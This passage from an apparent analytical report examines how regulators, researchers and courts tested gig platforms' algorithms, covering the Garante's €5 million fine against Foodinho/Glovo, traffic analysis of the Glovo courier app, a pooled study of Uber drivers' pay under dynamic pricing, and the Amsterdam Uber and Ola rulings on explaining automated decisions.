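| Customer rating before rescaling | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Customer rating after rescaling | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Score without rescaling** | **3.52** | **3.64** |
| **Score with rescaling** | **3.26** | **3.11** |

Without rescaling, B is ahead because of the extra deliveries. With rescaling, A is ahead because of a small difference in customer ratings.

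The result also depends on other couriers. Suppose someone with a customer rating of 2 starts work in the same city. Ratings now run from 2 to 5, so A's rescaled rating becomes 4.67 and B's becomes 4.33. Their scores become 3.48 and 3.55, and B is ahead again, although neither has done anything differently. To check a courier's score, an inspector would need the city's lowest and highest values at the time, as well as the courier's own data and the weights.

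Glovo then rescaled the total score in the same way. Rescaling stretches the gaps between couriers' scores but cannot change their order, so it would affect bookings only if the calendar opened at fixed scores. In February 2024, Foodinho told the Garante that it intended to stop rescaling so that it would process less data.

The Garante thought that customer feedback was inherently open to discrimination, because a rating can reflect how the customer perceives the courier. In 2019 Glovo had given customers' ratings a weight of 15%, less than half their later weight in Florence. A court in Palermo had ruled in November 2023 that the other three measures in the score were discriminatory, so between them the court and the Garante had objected to every part of it. But the Garante reasoned from how the measures worked and did not compare scores by sex, age or origin.

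### What Foodinho said and what the data showed

The Garante could test several of Foodinho's statements against the company's own records.

| Foodinho's statement | Evidence the Garante used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Italy did not use "Bad rating" or "Many reassignments" as reasons to close or block accounts. | Reasons that operators had entered in result.csv | Operators had used both. |
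| Outside call centres only signed up couriers and helped them during deliveries. | The same file | Call-centre staff had also closed accounts. |
| Couriers could freely choose their slots. | Figures on how full each slot was | Many slots were completely full, including some in Rome and Milan every day. |
| Staff reviewed deactivations. | The database query behind the expert report | The query could not find deactivations without a named operator. |
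| The platform did not show couriers in other countries. | Screenshots from the head of operations' account | It showed their positions and phone numbers. |
| The app received the same rating, 4.5, for every courier in Italy. | A request to the live server | The server returned 4.5. |

The block reasons "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" matter because Italian law forbids platforms from excluding couriers or reducing their work for refusing jobs. In March 2023 Foodinho wrote that both reasons appeared in its software only because every country used the same platform, and that it had asked its parent company to switch them off. But result.csv, which came from data Foodinho had supplied for its own expert report, showed that operators had entered both as reasons for deactivations.

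This disproved the company's statement, but the decision gives no figures for how often operators used either reason. A menu choice is also imperfect evidence of why someone closed an account, as the "other" on Galassi's record shows. Reassigning usually meant refusing an order or cancelling it after accepting, but Glovo's list of frauds included picking up an order, reassigning it and keeping the contents. Operators may have recorded some of those frauds as reassignments. Reading the notes on a sample of accounts could have settled this.

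Staff training slides gave the Garante further evidence that couriers faced consequences for refusing work. According to the slides, Glovo removed the "guaranteed" status from a slot if the courier reassigned every order in it, and the rule could vary by city. The Garante took this to mean the courier lost the booking. Foodinho replied that the measure protected customers and the service without reducing anyone's work. The quoted parts of the slides do not define "guaranteed", so it is hard to judge from them alone who was right.

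The figures on full slots weakened Foodinho's claim that couriers chose their hours freely. The company had also undermined that claim by telling couriers that a missed booking harms others who could have taken the slot. But a full slot does not show how many couriers wanted it and failed to get it, or whether they had low scores. The Garante established that places ran out but did not measure how much work couriers lost.

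### The expert report

Foodinho relied heavily on its expert report to argue that people, rather than software, closed accounts. The experts counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022 and concluded that staff could have handled that many themselves. The Garante obtained the experts' database query, which selected only records in which an operator's email address had a particular format. The query would therefore have missed any account that the system closed without an operator, so the report could not show that there were none.

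The Garante also argued that the experts had underestimated the workload. The experts' figure comes to about 13 deactivations a day, while the inspectors' total for the year comes to about 17, and staff had to deal with blocks as well. This argument is weaker, because a team could consider 17 cases a day with some care, and neither figure measures the time spent on each case. The difference also does not prove that software closed the remaining accounts, since the query could have missed employees whose email addresses had a different format.

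The evidence about the approval of new couriers' documents was stronger. The experts had used averages over the whole period to argue that people could have checked every document. In the detailed data, the Garante found peaks, hidden by those averages, when the system had approved documents considerably faster than the experts themselves considered humanly possible.

For the excellence score, the report cited 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The Garante noted that staff had corrected scores and changed slots but had not assigned the original scores. The changes were also few for a company with thousands of couriers. The Garante concluded that the score, the assignment of orders, the blocks and some deactivations were automated decisions. It named several types of deactivation that left staff little to judge, such as deactivation for using bots to book slots. In treating these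 as automated, it relied partly on Foodinho's failure to show that human review made a difference.

The inspectors tested the assignment of orders much less. Foodinho supplied the list of inputs in a letter, and the decision describes no attempt to work out from past orders why one courier got a delivery and another did not. It also doesn't describe the inspectors recalculating any courier's excellence score, even though Foodinho had disclosed the weights for Florence and the inspectors had seen the table of scores.

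### Foodinho's defence

Foodinho again argued that Spain's authority was responsible, because the Spanish parent owned the platform and determined how it worked. The Garante cited the Court of Cassation's ruling and the company's contracts and privacy notices, in which Foodinho itself accepted responsibility for Italian couriers' data.

Foodinho called the second case a "photocopy" of the first and said the Garante could not punish it twice for the same conduct. The Garante replied that the second case covered a later period and several new practices, including facial recognition. Foodinho had listed many of these differences in its defence. If Foodinho's argument had succeeded, a company could have continued an unlawful practice after its first fine without risking another.

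Foodinho said that it made no automated decisions and that, if it did, the exception for contracts allowed them. The Garante objected that couriers lacked an effective way to contest a decision; it had never disputed the exception. Couriers could complain to customer support about bad ratings in general, but Foodinho provided no information about how it handled such complaints or how they ended.

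Foodinho said it used facial recognition to fight *caporalato*, the illegal recruitment and exploitation of workers, which in food delivery can involve renting out accounts. The company had adopted the checks after discussing the problem with the local prefecture. The Garante answered that no Italian law specifically allowed biometric checks on workers for this purpose. It added that a courier could pass the check and then hand the phone to someone else, and that Glovo had managed without the checks for more than seven months. That pause shows that deliveries can continue without facial recognition, but it is little evidence of whether the checks reduced account renting. Determining that would require comparing the periods with and without them.

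Foodinho also argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead, so the message could not have breached Galassi's rights. The Garante noted that Italian law gives relatives and others certain rights over a dead person's data, and that in any case living couriers received the same automatic message. The company said that standard messages were unavoidable because it had signed contracts with 120,857 couriers since 2016. The Garante did not object to standard messages as long as the company used different ones for different situations.

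### Which faults came back

The Garante found most of the 2021 faults again in 2024. Foodinho still gave couriers incomplete and inconsistent information, collected more data than it needed and monitored couriers without a union agreement or permit. Staff in other countries could still see Italian couriers' data until February 2024. The company still lacked the Article 22 safeguards, and the Garante now applied this finding to blocks and some deactivations as well as to the score and order assignment.

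Some of Glovo's practices had become worse. It kept recordings of phone calls for three months at the time of the first case and for 36 months by the second. Some of the route maps it stored were more than four years old.

Foodinho made partial progress on impact assessments. By the second case it had written one for facial recognition, and in February 2024 it added one for the excellence score and location tracking. The Garante found the first legally flawed and criticised the second for leaving out blocks, deactivations and order assignment. The 2024 findings do not include two administrative faults found in 2021, one in the company's register of data processing and the other its failure to notify the Garante of its data protection officer.

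The new infringements concerned practices that had started since the first inspection or that the Garante had not examined then:

- Foodinho used facial recognition without a legal basis.
- It sent unnecessary data to outside companies, and marketing messages to couriers without a valid legal basis.
- It reduced work for couriers who refused orders, and in some cases closed their accounts.
- It let call-centre staff close accounts without showing that it had given them proper instructions.
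- It made couriers legally responsible for tasks such as keeping records of data processing, which they were in no position to do.
- It ignored a 2022 Italian law on informing workers about automated systems until May 2023, and its later notices were still incomplete.

Foodinho made some changes while the case was open. It removed the fixed rating in January 2024. In February it removed "Bad rating", "Many reassignments" and five other reasons from the menu for closing and blocking accounts, and restricted access from other countries. It also drafted new messages for couriers, but had not used them by the time of the decision. The Garante concluded that most of the unlawful practices were continuing and that Foodinho had made no significant changes in response to the 2021 decision.

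### The second set of orders

On 13 November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. It treated the 2021 decision as an aggravating factor and the company's willingness to make some changes as a mitigating one. It also banned the use of couriers' biometric data and set deadlines for the other corrections, counted from the day Foodinho received the decision.

| Deadline | What Foodinho had to do |
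|---|---|
| 30 days | Delete couriers' biometric data. |
| 60 days | Rewrite its messages, privacy notices and impact assessments; set proper storage periods; provide human review of automated decisions; turn off location tracking when the app is in the background; comply with the rules on remote monitoring. |
| 60 days to start and 90 more to finish | Check whether the algorithms give correct results; prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback; stop penalising couriers for refusing work; find out what data outside software collects; review who abroad can see Italian couriers' data. |
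| 60 days to start and 120 more to finish | Limit the data it sends to outside companies. |

Some of these orders repeated those of 2021. Foodinho again had to check its algorithms for errors and examine the use of feedback each time it changed the score. The order on human review was more specific than before and required Foodinho to train the staff who reviewed automated decisions and to let them overrule the software.

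As with Deliveroo, the Garante did not set an acceptable error rate or require an outside auditor, and Foodinho had to report on its compliance within 90 days, before its deadline for finishing the checks. The Garante did not order Foodinho to publish that report or the results.

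## Tests from outside: app traffic and drivers' own data

The Garante sent inspectors back to Foodinho in July 2023 after receiving a report about the Glovo courier app. Outside researchers cannot enter an office or demand a database, but they can examine the app on a phone they control, as a small research group did with Glovo. They can also collect the personal data that the GDPR entitles workers to request, as computer scientists at Oxford did with Uber.

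### A device left alone for 48 hours

The Glovo research began with a rider who lost their account the day after taking part in a strike. According to Priori's *Reverse engineering per le masse* (2024), the company attributed the loss to an unspecified technical error on its servers. When the rider's lawyer made an access request, the company answered that it had kept only contract and registration data. That answer is hard to reconcile with the years of route maps that the Garante later found on the platform.

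Gaetano Priori belongs to Reversing.works, which operated as Tracking Exposed until 2023. The group could not study a closed account, so a volunteer lent it a working one. It could not recreate the circumstances in which the first rider lost the account, so it decided to examine which data the app collected and where the app sent them.

The researchers installed the app on a clean Android device and left it running for 48 hours without touching it. Nobody was working a shift, so any location data that left the device came from outside working hours. They collected three kinds of evidence:

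- The app's code and its list of permissions showed what it could do, which included reading the precise location while in the background.
- A program on the device logged each time the app read the location.
- A proxy, which relays traffic between the device and the internet and decrypts it on the way, showed what left the device and who received it.

They needed all three, because an app may never use a permission, and may read the location without sending it anywhere.

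In July 2021 the log showed the app reading the location just before two in the morning. The app was sending coordinates to Braze, Glovo's messaging supplier. When the group repeated the test in September 2022, it could not read the traffic to mParticle, which combines data about how people use an app. The mParticle code inside the app checked whether it had reached the genuine server and broke off the connection when it reached the proxy instead. Apps do this to protect users from eavesdroppers, but it also hides data from researchers. An empty log can therefore mean that the app sent nothing or that it would not connect through the proxy. The group disabled the check on its own device and found coordinates in the mParticle traffic as well. A third test in July 2023 gave similar results.

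Testing one account on one device can prove that an app does something, but it cannot show how many couriers are affected. Glovo also released a new version about once a week, so each run tested a version that was soon replaced. Repeating the test over two years partly made up for this. Foodinho later told the inspectors that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking, which could explain the first result but not the other two.

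### The rating of 4.5

The traffic to Glovo's own servers included a field called "rating", with the value 4.5. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, the researchers concluded that this was neither the excellence score nor any other score Glovo disclosed, and called it a hidden rating. AlgorithmWatch went further, writing that the score was active and rated the courier's performance. Glovo declined to comment.

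The evidence was too thin for that, because with a single account, a personal score looks the same as a constant that every courier receives. Checking a second volunteer with a different work record would have been easy, and two different values would have pointed to a real score. The inspectors' request to the server later supported Foodinho's statement that the value was a constant, though the field also led them to Glovo's stored table of customer ratings.

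### What reached the Garante

The Garante rejected the group's first warning, which Tracking Exposed sent informally in 2022, because the data were too old, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms*. In 2023 Reversing.works sent the authority a technical report with new data that it could check quickly.

The 2024 Garante Privacy decision mentions a report about the courier app that arrived on 7 July 2023, but does not name the sender. Inspectors were in Foodinho's office 19 days later. Foodinho corrected the Braze setting on 22 August, so inspectors who arrived in September would have found the app already changed.

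| Finding from outside | What the Garante established |
|---|---|
| The app tracked couriers outside working hours. | Confirmed. Google Maps, built into the app, collected locations outside booked slots, and Glovo's systems received them. |
| The app sent personal data and locations to Braze and mParticle. | Confirmed, partly by the inspectors and partly by Foodinho's written answers. |
| Glovo's privacy policy did not mention these two companies. | Foodinho had not properly informed couriers. Even its February 2024 notice listed only general types of supplier. |
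| Glovo gave couriers a hidden rating. | The field existed, but the evidence pointed to a fixed value. |

The second row shows why the traffic test was useful even to inspectors who could open the company's systems. If they had relied only on the backend, they could have missed the most sensitive data, the couriers' locations. In the backend, the inspectors saw that Braze received couriers' ID numbers, email addresses and phone numbers, and that mParticle received ID numbers, but the record of the visit does not list locations among these data. The locations left through software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that runs inside the app on the courier's phone. Foodinho told the inspectors that the SDKs could send further data, and supplied the details in September, after its technical staff had looked into it.

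The Garante concluded that the app had systematically sent off-duty couriers' locations to Google Maps and Braze without the couriers' knowledge. It also found that Foodinho had not fully understood how the SDKs worked, so interviews with its managers would have revealed little about these transfers. In January 2024 the company promised regular technical audits of the data going to its suppliers, but its update the following month did not mention the audits.

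Traffic analysis cannot show what happens to data after it reaches the server. Foodinho said that it received locations from outside working hours but did not use them, and no test on a phone could check whether that was true. The Garante did not need to check, because it objected to the collection itself. The research also never explained why the first rider lost the account after the strike, because that information was on Glovo's servers or known to its staff.

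In *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by EDRi, Reversing.works says it uncovered the off-shift tracking and the data sharing with third parties. It urges unions to use the same technique, but says the research is expensive and the people who do it need legal protection.

### Pooling the files of 258 drivers

A worker who makes an access request usually receives only their own data. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the replies that 258 Uber drivers in the UK had received, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They call their study the first large algorithm audit to use access requests, apart from a German project on credit scores.

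The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, to make the requests for them. Uber typically sent between 40 and 45 files for each driver, which were hard to understand without a lot of cleaning. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers before pooling the data, and worked with a group of 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

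They wanted to know what had changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023 and, according to drivers, covered the whole UK by that summer. Before then, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its share varies. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, and barred them from asking. But the passenger's fare still appeared in the access-request files, so the researchers could calculate:

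Uber's cut = 1 − (driver's pay / passenger's fare)

The files had no trip number to connect fares with payments, so the researchers matched them by time. For trips before February 2022, they could check this method against Uber's known commission, and the results agreed. Uber then reorganised its payments after a UK Supreme Court ruling on drivers' status, and for a year, until February 2023, the fare field did not contain the passenger's fare. The study therefore has no figures for Uber's cut in the year just before dynamic pricing. The missing fares could show when Uber's commission in the UK became variable. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says this happened in 2022, earlier than the study assumes.

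### Pay, waiting time and Uber's cut

Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time a driver spends with a passenger or on the way to one. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a job. The pay figures below compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, but fuel, insurance and other costs have not been deducted.

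| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
| Uber's mean cut | 25% | 25% | none |

Most of the fall in pay came from longer waits. The share of logged-in time that drivers spent on trips or on the way to pick-ups, roughly the first row divided by the second, fell from 60% to 53%. For a driver who spends 30 hours a week on trips and pick-ups, waiting would rise from about 20 hours to 26. Binns and colleagues write that waiting rose by just over an hour a week, which looks too small. Their graph shows hours per day, so they may have meant "a day". They also found that in most months since 2023 drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

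Uber's cut became much more uneven. It exceeded 50% on some trips, while on others Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The company had already responded to press reports of cuts as high as 47%, saying that such figures did not hold when averaged over a week and that its share had been stable for many years. The unchanged mean supports Uber on this point. But the mean gives every trip equal weight, and Uber tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares. Three invented trips show the effect:

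| Trip | Passenger's fare | Uber's cut | Uber keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 6% | £0.60 |
| 2 | £20 | 29% | £5.80 |
| 3 | £40 | 40% | £16.00 |
| **Total** | **£70** | **32%** | **£22.40** |

The mean of the three percentages is 25% and the median is 29%, as in the study. Yet Uber keeps 32% of the money, compared with £17.50 under the old fixed commission. In the real data, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. The study does not mention adjusting the amounts for inflation, which may account for part of the rise. Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut around the end of 2024, but a weekly average does not show how the cut varies from trip to trip.

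The researchers also followed the 114 drivers who had data for every month from a year before the change to a year after. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers describe this as a larger drop than in the whole sample, but the published amounts show a drop of £1.45 for these drivers and £3.14 for the whole sample. They may have treated inflation differently in the two comparisons.

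The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is its weakest. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, tested them on another year's, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers concluded that drivers' experience of which trips paid well had lost much of its value. But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, these older models should have failed too. Unstable models or changes in Uber's data fields could also have produced the very low scores.

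### Who took part and what else changed

The 258 drivers were volunteers, about one in 400 of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they were probably more likely to have had problems with the company. Many may have joined because their pay had fallen, which would exaggerate the drop. This bias is less of a concern for Uber's cut, since drivers could not see it and so could hardly have volunteered because of it.

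Binns and colleagues compared their sample with other data on drivers and found it similar, though slightly younger. In the sample, 58% of drivers were under 40, far above Transport for London's figure of 32% for all the capital's private hire drivers. An earlier study with an Uber employee among its authors gave a much closer figure of 52% for Uber drivers.

Even a representative sample would not show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently recruited many new drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. This recruitment is a serious alternative explanation because most of the loss came from waiting. Demand and traffic may also have changed. Recruitment applies less as an explanation for the variation in Uber's cut, which the researchers attribute directly to dynamic pricing because a fixed commission cannot vary from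 trip to trip. Comparing London with cities that got dynamic pricing a few months later could help separate the causes, but most of the drivers worked in London and Uber has not published when each region switched.

The pooled data also did not show why some drivers did better than others. Both groups had worked similar hours and had similar experience, but the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered. Uber's software may favour drivers who rarely refuse, or drivers who accept more trips may simply wait less. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers partly based on their behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". His remark is evidence that offers depend on who the driver is, but it does not explain how. To explain a single offer, an investigator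 would need the inputs and the rule that Uber's server used at that moment.

The method depends on what companies hand over. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get replies, and drivers have gone to court in Amsterdam over what Uber and its competitor Ola must disclose. A company can also give an incomplete answer, as Glovo appears to have done with the striking rider. Traffic analysis can partly check these answers by revealing data that a company collects but leaves out of its reply.

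### The lawsuit over dynamic pay

In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange International sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using dynamic pay, according to *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation to its members. Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model* reports that Worker Info Exchange International wanted Uber to return to transparent pay-setting under human supervision, and links the demand to the Oxford research. Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth Capital agreed to finance the claim.

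In September 2026, the organisation filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania (TaxiPoint, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It claims that the pay system breached privacy laws and pushed down earnings (Booth, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, 2026).

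UK drivers say they have lost £5,300 a year. At the study's figure of £3.14 an hour, a driver logged in for about 32 hours a week would lose that much. The two estimates are therefore similar, but any damages calculated from the study's figure would be open to the same doubts about its use of volunteers and about what caused the loss.

The legal case also depends on facts that the drivers' data cannot establish. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026) reports that the claimants accuse Uber of setting pay through automated decisions that breach the GDPR, and of unlawfully using drivers' past data to train its algorithm. Uber categorically rejects the allegations. The pooled files can help show that the system affects drivers significantly, which is one condition of Article 22. They are much less useful for showing whether staff play any part in setting pay, or what data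 Uber used for training.

The Dutch authority's fine against Uber concerned blocked and closed accounts rather than pay, so it does not settle these questions either. The drivers would probably need Uber's internal development records to prove their claim about training.

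## Uber and Ola in Amsterdam: drivers ask courts for explanations

Years before the collective action over dynamic pay, drivers went to court in Amsterdam to make Uber and its competitor Ola explain their software. All but one, who worked in Portugal, worked in the UK, and they had the support of Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union. They sued in the Netherlands because a Dutch company, Uber B.V., owns the Uber app. Ola, whose parent company is in Bangalore, also had a Dutch subsidiary.

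There were three cases. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* gives the number of drivers in each by the time of the appeal:

- In the Uber access case, six drivers wanted their personal data and an explanation of how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings.
- In the Uber deactivation case, four drivers wanted to know how Uber had concluded that they were committing fraud and closed their accounts.
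- In the Ola case, three drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how Ola scored them for fraud, profiled their earnings and allocated rides.

### The rulings of March 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases on 11 March 2021. Ola had argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted evidence for disputes about their employment status. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021), the court ruled that people don't have to give a reason for an access request, and that a second motive does not make the request abusive. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023) contrasts this use of access rights in a labour dispute with the way legislators designed them.

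The drivers had less success getting the software explained. Article 15 of the GDPR clearly entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions, so the court considered whether each system made decisions without human involvement and whether those decisions significantly affected drivers.

Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, describes Uber's matching system as Uber presented it. The software groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best matches, using location, direction of travel, traffic, geography, estimated arrival time and the drivers' own preferences. It also avoids pairing a driver with a passenger who once gave that driver one star. The court accepted that the system had some influence on drivers' work but did not consider it significant. It reached the same conclusion about Ola's trip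 assignment, earnings profiles and system for detecting irregularities.

Ola still had to give the drivers the personal data behind its fraud probability score and earnings profiles, and tell them which categories it had put them in. The drivers could therefore check whether the data was right, but not how Ola used it.

The exception was Ola's system of penalties and deductions. When the software classified a ride as invalid, it took money from the driver, and Ola's own description showed that nobody reviewed the decision first. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so drivers could check whether the decision was correct and lawful. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, write that to their knowledge no European court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

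In the deactivation case, Uber said its staff decided whether to close an account. The drivers did not contest Uber's description of this review, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found no automated decision and did not order Uber to explain the software. It did order Uber to give two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decision. WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains that the court did so because Uber had never told these two drivers what fraud they were supposed to have committed.

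### The default judgment

In April 2021 news spread that an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate drivers dismissed by an algorithm. The order concerned different drivers from the March ruling, which it seemed to contradict. Five were British and one was Dutch, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. It was also a default judgment, made after Uber had not appeared to defend itself. In such cases Dutch courts grant a claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded.

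Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a blog hosted by Leiden University, date the judgment to 24 February 2021, two weeks before the other rulings. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) gives 14 April, which is probably closer to when the news came out. The court declared the dismissals automated decisions, annulled them, gave Uber a week to reopen the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. These drivers won a stronger remedy than those in the other three cases, but the judgment is poor evidence of how Uber closed accounts because nobody had challenged the drivers' version of events.

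### What the appeal court decided about each system

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly for the drivers in all three cases. According to their lawyer, Anton Ekker, the processes that the court treated as automated decisions included ride assignment, pricing, ratings, fraud probability scores and deactivations.

| System | Automated decision? | What the company had to explain or disclose |
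|---|---|---|
| Matching at Uber and ride allocation at Ola | Yes | How the software uses profiles to share out rides among waiting drivers |
| Uber's upfront pricing | Yes | How drivers' data and profiles affect prices and pay |
| Uber's driver ratings | Yes | How Uber arrives at a driver's average rating |
| Ola's fraud probability score | Yes | How the score affects the rides and fares a driver gets |
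| Ola's earnings profile | Yes, as part of ride allocation | How the profile affects the allocation |
| Uber's deactivations | Yes for three drivers, no for one | The personal data behind each of the three decisions, and the logic of the software |

The court also ordered the companies to disclose internal profiles of the drivers, including tags about their performance.

On pricing, the court looked at the combined effect of many small decisions. Uber applied its pricing system to every passenger, so the court described the results as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that together determined a driver's income. Losing 50p per trip, for example, would cost a driver who makes 100 trips a week £2,500 over 50 weeks. The same reasoning applies to matching, where missed rides matter much more if a driver is persistently disadvantaged.

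Because the court found that the pricing and matching involved automated decisions, Uber had to explain them, though the finding did not make them unlawful. The court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. They also had to supply drivers' data in a machine-readable format, and the court did not accept PDF files. In the access case, Uber had a month to comply after the drivers served it with the order.

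*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that aggregate weights describe all cases together, not the individual one. A made-up fraud score shows the difference:

score = 0.7 × cancellations + 0.3 × location irregularities

Suppose the software rates both factors from 0 to 10. A driver with 8 for cancellations and 0 for location scores 5.6, all of it from cancellations. A driver with 2 for cancellations and 10 for location scores 4.4, of which 3.0 comes from location. The weights alone would suggest to the second driver that cancellations were the main problem, but with their own two values as well, the driver can work out that it was location. This calculation is easy for a weighted sum. In a statistical model where the effect of one factor depends on the others, a list of average weights may not be enough to explain a score, even with the driver's data.

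### What Uber's reviewers did

In the deactivation case, the right to an explanation depended on what staff did in Uber's office in Krakow. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports Uber's description of the process. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. When it raised a signal, employees on the operational risk team investigated, and Uber closed the driver's account only if two of them agreed. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the signal.

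Uber accused some drivers of posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to see which rides were more expensive before accepting them. A reviewer could investigate either accusation, for example by comparing trip records or asking the driver.

The appeal court did not doubt that Uber had such a team, but it wanted evidence of what the team had contributed. Uber did not explain what qualifications and knowledge its staff had or how they had influenced the decisions about these drivers. There was no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to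 be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Unlike the other three, the fourth driver did not win an explanation of the software. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

An interview is good evidence that a person dealt with the case, but much weaker evidence that this person was free to reject the software's conclusion. Uber's staff could also have examined trip records thoroughly without phoning a driver. The court found that Uber had failed to prove meaningful review, not that the reviewers in Krakow approved whatever the software flagged. Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions, and said the rulings concerned only a few drivers from 2018 to 2020.

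The share of fraud signals that the reviewers dismissed would have been better evidence, though a team that dismisses only 1% may be approving signals without checking them or may have very accurate software. To find out which, an inspector could give experienced investigators a sample of the cases the team reviewed, mixed with ordinary accounts, without saying which ones the software had flagged. If the investigators found no fraud in 15% of the flagged cases, the original reviewers were probably deferring to the software. Neither court had this kind of evidence. The district court accepted Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it, and two years later the appeal court found much the same description inadequate.

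Human review mattered so much because the appeal court read Article 15 narrowly. It held that a company must explain the logic of a decision only if the decision is fully automated and has significant effects. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading. The Dutch wording of the article can also cover partly automated decisions, and Austria's data protection authority had ordered an explanation of one in 2020. Under the narrow reading, a company can avoid explaining influential software by having someone review its results properly. Drivers also have to show that the review was not meaningful before they can learn what information the reviewers got from the software, which would be some of the best evidence of whether the review was meaningful.

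### Trade secrets and fraud prevention

Uber and Ola also argued that they could keep their systems confidential even if the decisions were automated. They were concerned that competitors would copy the methods and that dishonest drivers would learn to evade them.

The appeal court ruled that the companies could not withhold everything about how their systems worked. As BDK Advokati explains, the GDPR allows an exception to the right to a copy of one's data when a copy would harm others, but the court held that this exception does not cover information about automated decisions. Dutch law has a broader exception, which lets a company refuse an access request where that is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court found a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could explain part of how the systems worked and still protect their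 secrets. It did not decide how much they could withhold.

That question came up within months, when Uber and three of the drivers returned to the district court to argue about whether the company had obeyed the order. Uber had told one driver that an automated rule considered how many cancelled rides he had received a fee for, how many rides he had performed, and the ratio between them in a given period:

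ratio = cancelled rides with a fee / rides performed

The rule had flagged the driver for possible fraud because he had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time. He wanted to know what ratio Uber regarded as fraudulent. According to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), Uber replied that publishing the limit would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below it. The judge agreed and held that Uber had told him enough for now.

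Uber's argument is reasonable for a limit still in use. It is less convincing for the limit that applied when Uber closed this driver's account, at least three years earlier, since the company could have changed it in the meantime. Even where the argument justifies withholding the limit from drivers, it doesn't justify withholding it from a judge or a regulator.

### The penalties and what the drivers received

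Uber gave the other two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, far less. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. It told them nothing about the automated signals that had triggered the review.

On 5 October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order in these two cases. It put the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, €584,000 covers 146 days, so the penalties must have started in mid-May, about five weeks after the appeal judgment. Uber owed the money to the drivers, although some press reports called it a fine. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, refused Uber's request to suspend or cap the penalties, and added that Uber might be deliberately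 withholding information to avoid revealing how its business made money.

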